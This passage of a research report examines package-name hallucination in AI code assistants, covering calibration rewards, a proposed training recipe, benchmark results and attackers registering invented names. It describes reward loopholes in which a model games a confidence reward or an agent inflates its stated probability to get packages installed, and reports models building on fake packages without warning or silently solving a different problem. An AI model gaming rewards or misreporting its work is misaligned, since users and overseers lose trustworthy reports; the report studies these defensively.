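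Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried reducing errors by having the model answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed. This lowered every model's ordinary accuracy score, and GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 point, the same method raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

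The models declined more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the double-answer method, so they would have done better by declining every question. Stating the penalty evidently doesn't make a model cautious enough, which is an argument for building the penalty into training.

### A reward for honest confidence

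A threshold only settles whether the model should name a package. To train it to give a probability, developers can reward each stated confidence c according to its distance from the truth y, which is 1 if the package exists and 0 if it doesn't:

reward = 1 − (y − c)²

This is 1 minus the Brier score for a single name. If the name exists with probability q, the expected reward is

1 − [q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²]

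Multiplying out the bracket gives q − 2qc + c², which is the same as q(1 − q) + (c − q)². The expected reward is therefore

1 − q(1 − q) − (c − q)²

The model's choice of c affects only the last term, which is zero when c = q and reduces the reward otherwise. The honest answer is therefore the best one. For a name with a 60% chance of existing, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if the package exists | Reward if it doesn't | Expected reward |
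|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

The training program can compute this reward without knowing q, because it only has to look up whether each name exists. When the model is equally unsure about many names, it earns the most reward by stating the fraction of them that exist.

Used alone, the reward has a loophole. An honest 60% earns 0.76 on average, but a model that recommends an obviously fake package and gives it 0% earns a full point. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, warn that earlier methods that reward only calibration could teach a model to do this. Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for being correct:

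reward = y − (y − c)²

A model that states its confidence honestly then earns q − q(1 − q) = q² on average, so it does best to choose the name that is most likely to exist. Damani and colleagues prove that the same holds for other proper scoring rules (scores that are best, on average, when the model states its true probability), provided they are bounded. Under the common logarithmic score, which is unbounded, a name with a 50% chance of existing would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a name certain to be fake.

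The penalty for guessing and the Brier reward are closely related. A model with confidence c should answer at every threshold below c and decline at every threshold above it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* rescales the score at each threshold so that no penalty becomes infinite, averages the scores over all thresholds, and gets the same reward as RLCR. Training with this reward therefore prepares the model for every level of caution, with equal weight on each.

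Weighting all thresholds equally may not suit packages, because the difference between 95% and 99.9% matters a lot to someone about to run an install command. If a model states 95% for a name with a 99% chance of existing, it loses only 0.0016 of the reward, so training would barely correct it. Giving high thresholds more weight would still produce a proper scoring rule, and training would correct errors at high confidence more strongly.

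### A training recipe for package names

No published study seems to have trained a code assistant to state the chance that its packages exist. Hillah and colleagues did calibrate probabilities for invented packages, but these came from a detector outside the model. The recipe below is therefore a construction that combines methods tested on other tasks:

1. Collect coding requests in several programming languages. Include recent topics, tasks for which no package exists, and prompts with planted names, meaning nonexistent packages that the user asks for. Without such hard cases, nearly every name would be real, and the model could do well by always stating about 95%.
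2. Let the model answer each request several times. Every answer contains code, the packages it needs and a probability for each package.
3. Look up each name in a dated copy of the registry and label it 1 if it is there and 0 if it isn't. Before the lookup, remove modules that come with the language and translate module names into package names.
4. Reward each stated probability with 1 − (y − c)². Use this reward to change only how the model writes the probabilities.
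5. Reward the code separately. Run it against tests on an isolated machine that can install only packages from the dated copy, and use the result to change only the code and the choice of packages.
6. Test the model on tasks and package names that were not in the training data. Measure calibration, discrimination, coding ability and how many packages the model still recommends.

The registry copy has a fixed date so that a name's label doesn't change during training. If the copy is older than the model, it also excludes names that attackers registered because the model invented them.

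If the two rewards are kept separate, the model can't raise its confidence reward by recommending obvious fakes or by adding numpy to every list as an easy success, because that reward doesn't influence which packages it names. If the assistant should also be able to decline, the reward for code can follow the threshold score, with 1 point for code that passes, 0 for admitting that it knows no suitable package, and a penalty for inventing one.

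Step 6 requires new names because the model sees the same names with the same labels repeatedly, and may memorise which of them exist. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model can judge a name it has never been tested on.

### The nearest experiments

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so doubt was often justified. For comparison, they also trained the same model with a reward for correct answers only.

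The model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for the model given ordinary training, and its expected calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other sets of questions that neither model had trained on, the error was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with ordinary training. The original model's error on those sets was 0.40, so ordinary training had made calibration worse. An error of 0.21 is still large, which suggests that training on general questions isn't enough and that an assistant needs training on package names.

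Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis, and its answers were less than half as long. The shorter version may be more practical for an assistant that recommends many packages.

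Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, ran the closest experiment on code. They argue that a combined reward puts conflicting pressures on an overconfident model, because the changes that make it more accurate also tend to make it more confident. Their method, DCPO, has the model write its answer and then its confidence, and trains each part only on its own reward.

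They trained Qwen3-8B, from 2025, in three ways and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a set of difficult programming problems, and on HumanEval+, an easier one:

| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5: solved | ECE | AUROC | HumanEval+: solved | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code only | 32.0% | 0.393 | 0.693 | 94.4% | 0.083 | 0.821 |
| Combined (RLCR) | 26.7% | 0.231 | 0.785 | 93.1% | 0.036 | 0.907 |
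| Separate (DCPO) | 31.4% | 0.223 | 0.796 | 94.7% | 0.034 | 0.914 |

Separate rewards improved calibration as much as the combined reward did, and barely reduced accuracy. This is the main reason to keep steps 4 and 5 of the recipe separate. The combined reward reduced accuracy more here than in the experiments of Damani and colleagues, perhaps because the problems were harder or because Ma and colleagues were testing a rival's method. Even with separate rewards, the model's confidence on LiveCodeBench was off by an average of 22 percentage points.

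Copying DCPO's penalty would be risky because it uses the plain distance between the stated confidence and the target, not the squared distance. If the target is 0 or 1, a name with a 60% chance of existing has an expected penalty of 0.48 when the model states 60%, but only 0.40 when it states 100%. Squared distance avoids this problem. Ma and colleagues instead soften it by basing the target partly on how many of eight attempts at the same problem succeeded. With packages, each attempt may name a different one, so the average would be weak evidence about any particular name.

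The Brier reward may not be essential either. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines it with rewards that depend on how many questions a model can answer at a given tolerance for errors. Removing the Brier reward made little difference and sometimes helped.

Other researchers have tried to get code models to decline to answer without retraining them. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) told four open models from 2023–24 to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". They also warned the models of a high penalty for mistakes, but the models still tended to write incorrect code. The paper gives an example of this pattern but no rate.

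*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) uses a sample of solved tasks to set a rule for when the model should decline. The rule's statistical guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the sample. The rule still worked when the researchers set it using one collection of short Python problems and tested it on another. Requests that involve a library released last month could differ much more from the sample, and models invent more package names on such requests.

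### Sources of a confidence signal

Besides asking a model to state a number, engineers can estimate how sure it is from the probabilities of the tokens in the package name, from whether repeated answers agree, or with a probe, a small program trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations. Damani and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same questions. The answers in the first four rows come from the model they trained only to be correct.

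| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other questions: AUROC | Other questions: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Probe of the last layer | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second model trained to judge answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated number after RLCR training | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

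Token probabilities ranked the HotpotQA answers best. They were far too high, but rescaling could correct that. On mathematics problems, however, their AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the answer's tokens are almost certain by the time it writes them. An assistant that has already discussed a package in its reasoning would probably have the same problem.

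In code, too, a high token probability is a poor guide to correctness. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, an older model, complete thousands of lines of code. Only 52% of the lines with an average token probability above 90% passed the tests. A real package name can also have a low probability, as the scikit-image example showed.

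Checking whether repeated answers agree requires no access to the model's internals, but the developer pays for every extra answer. The check works best when mistakes vary between answers. But Spracklen and colleagues found that many invented names recur every time a model receives the same prompt, and an agreement check would rate all of these as certain. It would also rate real packages as doubtful whenever the model alternates between two good ones.

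More refined measures are based on how far apart the answers are. In *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), one such measure correlated at −0.62 with the correctness of GPT-3.5's programs, compared with −0.24 for semantic entropy, an older measure. Distance is less informative for package names, since two very different names may both be real.

Developers can ask any model to state its confidence as a number, including models they can reach only through a company's service, but without special training the number is often much too high. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) asked three models how likely their code was to be secure. The calibration error was between 0.41 and 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Coder-Next, and about 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, nearly all of it from overconfidence.

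Models can also be underconfident. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the closest analogue to package recommendation, tested four models that recommended items from a catalogue and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between 0.6% and 2.7% of the films they recommended were missing from the catalogue, compared with 49% to 61% of the toys. All four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys. A code assistant might likewise be underconfident about Python packages and overconfident about Rust ones, in which case no single correction would work for both. This is one reason to train on several registries.

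Probes need access to the model's activations, so only the company that runs a closed model can probe it. The probe in the table performed poorly, but it was simple and used only the last layer. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that when CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote failing programs, their activations in many middle and later layers were more spread out than when they wrote working ones. The evidence is only exploratory, but a probe of those layers might do better.

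The same study's results are a reason to be cautious about every signal that doesn't involve retraining. None of its 17 measures of uncertainty, which included token probabilities, agreement and another model's judgement, had an AUROC above 0.70. Rescaling reduced CodeLlama's Brier score on one benchmark from 0.459 to 0.248, but stating the model's average success rate every time would have done as well. But these measures had to predict whether a whole program works. Whether a package exists is a narrower question and may be easier for a model to judge.

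### Forms the signal can take

The assistant can mark each doubtful dependency, much as a spelling checker underlines a word. This takes little of the developer's attention and shows exactly which names to check. But it can produce many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommended packages are invented, and the assistant marks 80% of the invented names and 10% of the real ones. It then marks 40 invented names and 95 real ones, so about 70% of the marks are false alarms. Developers who keep finding that marked packages are real may stop checking them.

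An assistant can explain in a sentence why it is unsure, for example because it can identify a tool for the task but not the name of its package. But the sentence is easy to miss in a long answer, and a developer who copies only the code never sees it. The assistant may also warn that a package might not exist and then write code that depends on it anyway, which is known as hedged compliance.

A refusal avoids this if the assistant offers an alternative, such as an older package it is sure of or a function written without one. A bare refusal is often the wrong choice, since about 95% of the names that leading models produce are real. A refusal is most useful when the user asks for a planted name, because the assistant can then correct the mistake instead of building on it.

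The model's doubt can also trigger a lookup. *When to Answer and When to Defer* (2026) proposes that a code model should use outside tools when its confidence is low, but gives no results. For packages, the agent would look up doubtful names in the registry and use the rest without checking. This saves little if the agent can easily check every name.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an agent should pause when a specific condition for its next action is missing, such as a required input or permission, rather than when its general confidence is low. The agent then asks the user, makes a limited check or hands the task over, and records why it stopped. Under this rule, it would pause before installing a package that nobody had verified, however confident the model was. The model's stated confidence would still help decide what to do after the check, for instance when the package exists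 but the model isn't sure it is the one the developer meant.

### How programmers respond to highlighted doubt

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether highlighting helps programmers correct a model's code. Thirty programmers worked on three short Python tasks, starting from flawed solutions by OpenAI's Codex model. They saw the code with no highlights, with highlights on the tokens Codex had given the lowest probability, or with highlights on the tokens a programmer was most likely to change.

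Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no benefit over plain code. In one example, it marked a function name that had a low probability only because the model could have chosen many other names. Highlighting code that programmers were likely to change helped them finish faster and concentrate their edits on the marked places, and they rated these highlights as more useful.

This result favours training a model to estimate whether a package exists over displaying the model's token probabilities, but the size of the benefit is hard to predict. Vasconcelos and colleagues knew which tokens to highlight because other programmers had already corrected the same solutions, and an assistant would have to use less reliable predictions. All the participants worked for one large technology company, and the study didn't cover invented packages.

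The programmers strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, which could distract them and slow them down. They also wanted to know why the tool's confidence was low and to set how much doubt should trigger a highlight. An assistant could therefore hide the calibrated probability and shade a package name only when that probability falls below the developer's chosen threshold.

Developers may ignore the warnings. There seems to be no study of how they react to doubts about package names, but Hillah and colleagues cite a related experiment with 47 participants. Programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet believed their code was more secure. People who overrate an assistant's work may not pay much attention to a shaded word. But a package warning is much easier to act on, because checking a name takes seconds, while finding a security flaw takes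 skill.

### Agents that nobody is watching

When an agent works alone, there may be nobody to read its doubts until the task is finished. By then it may have installed the package and run the attacker's code. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, accounts for this by not counting a warning as abstention if the agent adds it only after taking a consequential action.

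For an agent, the model's stated confidence has to control whether a package is installed. The model could state a probability before each install command, and a separate program could block any command below the company's threshold until somebody approves it or a lookup confirms that the package exists. RLCR and DCPO both have the model state its confidence at the end of its answer, so the recipe would need a version for agents in which the probability comes after the package name but before the command.

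Training an agent in this setting creates a new incentive to exaggerate, because a low stated probability can block an installation and make the agent fail its task. If the reward for completing the task also shaped the stated probability, the agent would learn to report whatever number gets the package installed. Developers would have to keep the two rewards separate here too, and continue to judge the number only by whether the package exists.

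## Do models know which names are real?

Training a model to report its uncertainty can help only if something inside the model distinguishes real names from invented ones. If the model represents an obscure real package and an invented one identically, the honest probability is the same for both, and rewarding honesty can't separate them.

Supporters of lookups expect roughly this outcome, because a registry is an arbitrary list. A plausible name is on it if somebody uploaded a package under that name, which the spelling doesn't reveal. According to Churilov, PyPI had about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million in July 2026. Many of them must be too obscure to appear often in training text. Supporters of confidence training reply that models have seen the names of widely used packages thousands of times but have never seen most invented names. They argue that this difference should leave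 a trace inside the model that training could teach it to report.

### Asking a model about a name

Spracklen and colleagues ran the most direct test, on four models from 2023–24. They randomly sampled real and invented names that the models had produced and asked each model whether a name was "a valid Python package". Each model judged names from its own output and from other models' output.

| Model | Own names: precision | Own names: recall | Others' names: precision | Others' names: recall |
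|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Precision is the share of a model's verdicts of a given kind that are right, and recall is the share of names of that kind that it identifies. Three of the four models were more than 75% accurate at judging whether the package names they had generated were real. CodeLlama called most names valid, including most of the invented ones.

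Whether an accuracy of 75% is good depends on the mix of real and invented names. Only 3.59% of the Python packages GPT-4 Turbo recommended were invented, so on a sample with that mix, a model that always answered "yes" would score 96%. Spracklen and colleagues give neither the mix nor the number of names, but CodeLlama's scores suggest that about half were invented. If it accepted 90% of the real names and 70% of the invented ones in a half-invented sample, averaging over both kinds of name would give its precision of 0.66 and recall of 0.60. Other combinations might fit too, but if few of the names had been invented, calling nearly all of them valid would have helped CodeLlama's scores.

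If the recall figures are averages over real and invented names, they are also the AUROC of a yes-or-no answer, which doesn't depend on the proportion of each. GPT-4 Turbo would then have an AUROC of 0.89 on its own names and CodeLlama 0.60. The confidence signals that Damani and colleagues compared on general questions scored between 0.50 and 0.72, so package names may be easier to judge.

In Spracklen and colleagues' table, GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama were slightly more accurate at judging other models' names than their own, GPT-3.5 did the opposite, and DeepSeek did about equally well on both. Spracklen and colleagues take their result as a sign that models implicitly understand their own patterns of error, but the table doesn't support a claim that specific. The models were probably just judging how familiar or plausible a name looked.

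### How many warnings would be right

Suppose a current model flags 90% of invented names and 10% of real ones, which is close to GPT-4 Turbo's result. Suppose also that 4% of the names it recommends are invented, which is within the 3.6% to 5.0% range Churilov measured for leading models. Out of 1,000 recommended names, 40 are invented and 960 are real. The model flags 36 of the invented names, missing four, and also flags 96 of the real ones. Only 36 of its 132 warnings, or 27%, are correct.

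In general, if h is the share of names that are invented, r the share of invented names that the model flags, and f the share of real names that it flags, then

share of warnings that are right = r × h / (r × h + f × (1 − h))

The result depends heavily on h. The next table uses the same 90% and 10% for the leading models and for the small open models that Djire and colleagues tested.

| Setting | Invented names | Warnings per 1,000 names | Warnings that are right |
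|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, 2026 | 4% | 132 | 27% |
| Small open models, Python | 24.7% | 298 | 75% |
| Small open models, Rust | 43.6% | 449 | 87% |

Warnings are therefore least reliable for the models that invent the fewest names. If a leading model catches 90% of its invented names, it can flag at most 3.75% of real names for half of its warnings to be right. For nine in ten to be right, it can flag only about 0.4% of real names.

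The false-alarm rate in everyday use may be lower than in the test. Most recommendations are for famous packages, which a model should recognise easily. If Spracklen and colleagues sampled from a list of distinct names, obscure packages would have been far more common in the test than in real recommendations.

False alarms matter less to an agent, which could look up each flagged name automatically. But compared with checking every name, checking only the flagged ones would save only 868 quick lookups per 1,000 names and would miss four invented names.

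### Names that come back every time

Spracklen and colleagues also took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% reappeared in all ten runs, 39% never reappeared, and only 18% reappeared in some runs but not others.

The names that never recurred look like accidents of sampling, and a model might well be able to report that it was unsure of them. Names that recurred every time are harder to catch because the model produces them as consistently as it produces numpy. That would also explain why filtering out unlikely tokens didn't help.

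Some of this consistency may come from the experiment's settings. In their main test, Spracklen and colleagues asked for package lists at a temperature of 0.01, where a model gives almost the same answer every time. If they kept that setting for the repeats, a name could recur ten times even if the model gave it only a slightly higher probability than the alternatives.

Repetition also measures how likely a model is to write a name, which may not match its answer when asked whether the package exists. The two tests used the same four models, and three of them recognised most invented names as fake when asked. Nobody seems to have checked whether the names models repeat are also the ones they fail to recognise as fake. If they are, reported doubt would be weakest for the names most useful to an attacker.

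### Requests that no code can satisfy

*Refusing the Impossible*, from September 2026, tests how models respond when the user's request contains the mistake. The benchmark has 270 impossible requests in six programming languages. Some ask for a package or language feature that doesn't exist, some ask for an algorithm that would violate a theorem, and some contain a misspelled package name. Another 91 requests serve as controls that are nearly identical to impossible ones but solvable, for instance because a real package replaces the invented one.

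The researchers gave these requests to 17 open models from 2023–26, with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the 6,137 responses. They labelled 138 responses by hand, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 94%.

The models made something up in 54% of their responses to the impossible requests and refused in 31%. In the remaining 15%, they found a sound solution, such as correcting the misspelled name. MiniMax-M3 made something up least often (23%) and CodeLlama 7B most often (90%). Only one of the 1,547 responses to the solvable controls was a wrongful refusal.

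Planted package names were among the hardest cases. The models accepted nonexistent npm packages 94% of the time, Rust packages 87% and PyPI packages 63%. They failed only 14% of the time on misspelled names of real packages. A model can catch a misspelling if it has learned the real name, but to reject a well-formed invented name it needs evidence that no package has that name.

The package results come from only 12 npm names and 10 Rust names, all of which the researchers made up. The models agreed about them, though. Ten of the 12 npm requests fooled at least 16 of the 17 models.

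The gap between impossible algorithms and nonexistent packages widened as models got larger. These are the shares of responses in which the models made something up:

| Model size | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent | npm and Rust packages only | Misspellings and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% | 34% |
| 14–32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% | 10% |
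| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% | 13% |

The researchers ran the 12 models in the two smaller size groups with compressed weights, which may have made them worse, so the effect of size could be smaller than it looks. A comparison within one family also found no benefit from size for packages. OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters made things up equally often overall (46%), and the larger one was no better with plausible but nonexistent things (80% against 79%).

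DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model in the study, accepted all 22 of the planted npm and Rust names. But when Churilov gave it ordinary JavaScript requests, only 2.93% of the packages it named were invented. (The two studies may have used different versions, since DeepSeek can change the model behind its service.) That rate is probably low because the model chooses well-known packages, which doesn't help when the user supplies the name.

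MiniMax-M3 was the exception among the large models, accepting only half of the planted npm and Rust names. It also reasons at such length that on 28 of the 361 requests it used up its allowance of 16,384 tokens without giving an answer. Reasoning alone doesn't explain its better result, since gpt-oss 120B also reasons before answering and accepted all 22 names.

### Answers without a warning

Of the responses in which a model made something up, 66% contained no caveat, 19% gave a warning but included the code anyway, and in 13% the model solved a different problem without telling the user.

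These shares cover every kind of request, and the results for packages are probably worse. The researchers also recorded which responses install, import or call something that doesn't exist. About 86% of these responses carried no caveat and about 13% were hedged. Both figures are rough, because the judge's labels for the type of behaviour matched the human labels only 67% of the time.

Better models hedged more often, though the trend across all 17 models was not quite statistically significant. Hedged compliance made up 4% of the failures of the two weakest models and 29% of those of the three strongest. The researchers suggest that models first learn to detect a problem and only later learn to act on it. That would favor confidence training, which depends on models detecting the problem.

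The wording of the request mattered too. Models made something up in 64% of responses when the user wanted an example for internal documentation and in 43% when the user was learning the language, a difference of 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 34). Each request appeared in only one wording, so some of the gap may come from the requests themselves. Still, models are apparently less likely to challenge a request that sounds like routine work.

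### Recognising a name and acting on it

A model that accepts a planted name may fail to recognize that the package doesn't exist, or it may be uncertain and follow the user's instructions anyway. Krishna and colleagues also found that naming a package in the prompt makes models much more likely to use it. Tests with planted names therefore measure how readily models follow instructions as well as what they know about packages.

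The yes-or-no test and the benchmark could reflect the same ability with different thresholds. A model may answer "no" on weak evidence when asked whether a package exists, but object only on overwhelming evidence when asked to write code. That would explain why it hardly ever refuses by mistake. If so, training could lower the threshold for objecting. But the names in the benchmark may instead have been more convincing than those in the earlier test, and nobody has asked the same models both questions about the same names.

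The closest evidence comes from Djire and colleagues, who planted nonexistent names in 1,000 prompts per language and, in one condition, asked the models to check and revise their own package lists. With JavaScript prompts, Gemma 3 4B's mentions of nonexistent packages fell from 1,692 to 567, so it must have been able to reject many of the names it had accepted. With Python prompts, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's package mentions that were nonexistent fell from 71% to 33%, but mainly because it named many more real packages. Its mentions of nonexistent packages fell only from 1,275 to 1,069. The check barely changed the smallest Gemma model's rate on JavaScript prompts.

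*Names Can Hurt* reports one small result in the other direction. Llama 3.1 8B, without any help, refused six of ten requests that named an invented package. With only ten requests, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and the much larger test by Djire and colleagues suggests that the same model usually complies with such requests.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names inside the model

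Researchers can also look for knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B process the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find features that respond to only one group.

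They found such features, mostly in the middle layers, and the best ones worked for all four kinds of name. A feature for known names responded to "Michael Jordan", and one for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan". The features also influenced the model's behavior. The smaller Gemma model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names when the researchers artificially strengthened its "unknown" feature. Strengthening the "known" feature could make it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

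Yet when asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. This is probably the best evidence that confidence training could work, because the model has a usable signal of which names it knows, but its answers don't reflect it.

However, a package can exist even if its name is unfamiliar to the model. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" features responded more often to these. A new or obscure package would probably look unfamiliar in the same way. A name can also be familiar without being a package in the language the user needs. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* reports that 38.9% of the most frequently invented Rust names clearly belong to another programming language or platform. A model may have seen such a name many times and correctly treat it as real, but still mistake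 it for a Rust package.

Other recent work gives mixed results. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested three measures of a model's confidence in its answers to general questions: the probability of the answer's words, a confidence score the model stated, and the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The paper concludes that models "often do not know when they are wrong", so rewording the least confident answers to sound unsure did not help readers spot errors. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), one reasoning model checked its own answers to multiple-choice science questions. The calibration error of these checks was 0.32 to 0.34, which is large but slightly lower than the 0.38 from the model's average token probabilities.

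*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses probes on coding models' internal activity to predict whether their programs will work and be secure. None of these studies tested whether that activity separates real package names from invented ones, and no published study seems to have done so.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The experiment would need several current models and, for each of them, names whose status in one registry is certain:

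- well-known packages published before the model's training data ended
- obscure packages from the same period
- packages published after the training data ended
- names that the model has invented, divided into those that keep coming back and those that appeared once
- equally plausible names that the model hasn't produced
- names that are real only in another registry

The real and invented names should be similar in length and style. Otherwise a probe might learn only that invented names tend to contain certain words. A simple classifier trained only on spelling would show how well it can distinguish real names from invented ones.

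Researchers would then test each name in three ways. First, they would ask the model whether the package exists and record the probability it assigns to "True". Second, they would include the name in a coding request and check whether the model flags it. Third, they would train a probe on the model's internal activity for some of the names and test it on the rest.

A fourth measurement could show whether the model has any sign of trouble before it writes a name. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) trains a probe to estimate, from the prompt alone, how likely the model is to give a wrong answer:

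risk(prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt) × (1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right)

The sum includes all the answers the model might give. For packages, researchers could estimate the risk by running each prompt 20 times and counting the answers that contain an invented name.

The most important comparison is between obscure real packages and invented names that the model generates repeatedly. If the model's own answers separate these two groups, say with an AUROC above 0.9 and few false alarms, it can already distinguish them well enough, and developers mainly have to get it to flag doubtful names while it writes code. If only the probe separates them, the model contains information that its answers don't reflect, which confidence training is meant to fix.

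If neither does better than the spelling classifier, the model has little information to report. Training could still make it memorise more of the registry, but it would have no basis for judging the remaining names, and a lookup would be more reliable. Separation could also be good for Python but poor for Rust, so the experiment should cover several registries.

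## Is a package that exists safe to install?

A lookup beats a model's memory on whether a name is registered. But a developer about to run an install command needs the answers to three questions:

- Is the name registered?
- Is it the package the model meant?
- Is its code benign?

A registry check covers only the first, and it is easy to read a "yes" as covering all three.

Each answer can be "no" for its own reasons. In an example that Churilov prints, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended `@dbml/sql-to-dbml` for drawing a diagram of a database and even gave a link to its npm page. There is no such package. (The prefix already belongs to somebody, so no outsider can register the name.)

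The second kind of failure happens to people who want to extract tables from PDF files. The Python package for this is tabula-py, but `pip install tabula` also succeeds and installs a different package, which PyPI's *tabula* page describes only as "Ascii table". The two are easy to confuse because tabula-py's module is called `tabula`, so correct code contains `from tabula import read_pdf`. tabula-py's *FAQ* tells users who can't run that line to uninstall tabula and then install tabula-py.

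The malicious release of litellm shows the third. The name and the package were right, but the code stole credentials.

The developer Tim Schipper (2026) looked up four names on PyPI on 2 September 2026 that *Names Can Hurt* gives as examples of invented packages. All four exist:

| Name | What PyPI has under it | What developers usually want |
|---|---|---|
| tabula | a text-table formatter, last release 2012 | tabula-py |
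| haystack | a tool for searching a program's memory, last release 2017 | haystack-ai |
| faiss | a single release from 2019 | faiss-cpu |
| pil | a long-dormant package | Pillow |

Schipper also collected the 34 packages that his own agents had tried to install in August. Only one was missing from the registries, an unpublished tool of his. An early version of his script had mistaken the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries" for package names, and all three were registered. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a lookup can succeed even for a word that was never meant as a package name.

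### When the attacker registers first

Spracklen and colleagues call filtering by registry ineffective as a defence, because an attacker can immediately publish a package under an invented name, which puts it on the list of valid packages. The check then does some harm, because it seems to confirm the assistant's recommendation to a cautious developer who might otherwise have wondered about an unfamiliar name. For example, a lookup would have exposed react-codeshift as an invented name until Eriksen harmlessly registered it in January 2026, and the same lookup has found a package since then.

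If few invented names are squatted, checking that a package exists still stops most invented packages, so "ineffective" is too strong. Suppose models mention packages 100,000 times, 4% of the mentions are invented, and 1% of the invented mentions carry squatted names. The check then stops 3,960 of the 4,000 invented mentions and passes 40. The 1% comes from Churilov's study, where it was the share of invented names that people registered within six months. It applies to mentions only if models produce the registered names about as often as the other invented names.

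The 99% success rate overstates the immediate protection, because the 3,960 names would have failed to install anyway. An attacker could do damage that day only through the other 40. Stopping the 3,960 matters only if somebody registers them later, which can happen quickly. In Churilov's study, the median time to registration for unpublished names was 89 days, and the shortest was 13.

Squatting also lowers the measured hallucination rate, because each hallucinated name that an attacker registers then looks like a real package. Anyone who repeated the count against the current registry would count the 40 as real and report a rate of 3.96% instead of 4%.

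### An attacker who chooses carefully

The first case assumes that squatted names are no more common in models' answers than other invented names. An attacker would do better to pick the names that models repeat most. In Churilov's study, the 104 names that all five models invented account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names. Models produced each of these shared names about 26 times on average, and each of the others 1.7 times.

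Not all of the 104 names can be registered. Four, with 148 mentions, have the prefix that belongs to Ember's organisation. Socket judged the other 12 npm names to be open. PyPI's security team found that 41 names on Churilov's earlier list were open, but did not say which. If all 41 are still among the shared names, and models mention them about as often as the average PyPI name in the set, the 53 open npm and PyPI names account for roughly 1,220 mentions, or 19% of the total.

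Applied to the same 4,000 invented mentions, this gives:

| Names that attackers hold | Stopped by a check | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of invented mentions | 3,960 | 40 |
| The 53 shared names thought to be open | about 3,230 | about 770 |
| All 100 shared names outside Ember's prefix | about 2,400 | about 1,600 |

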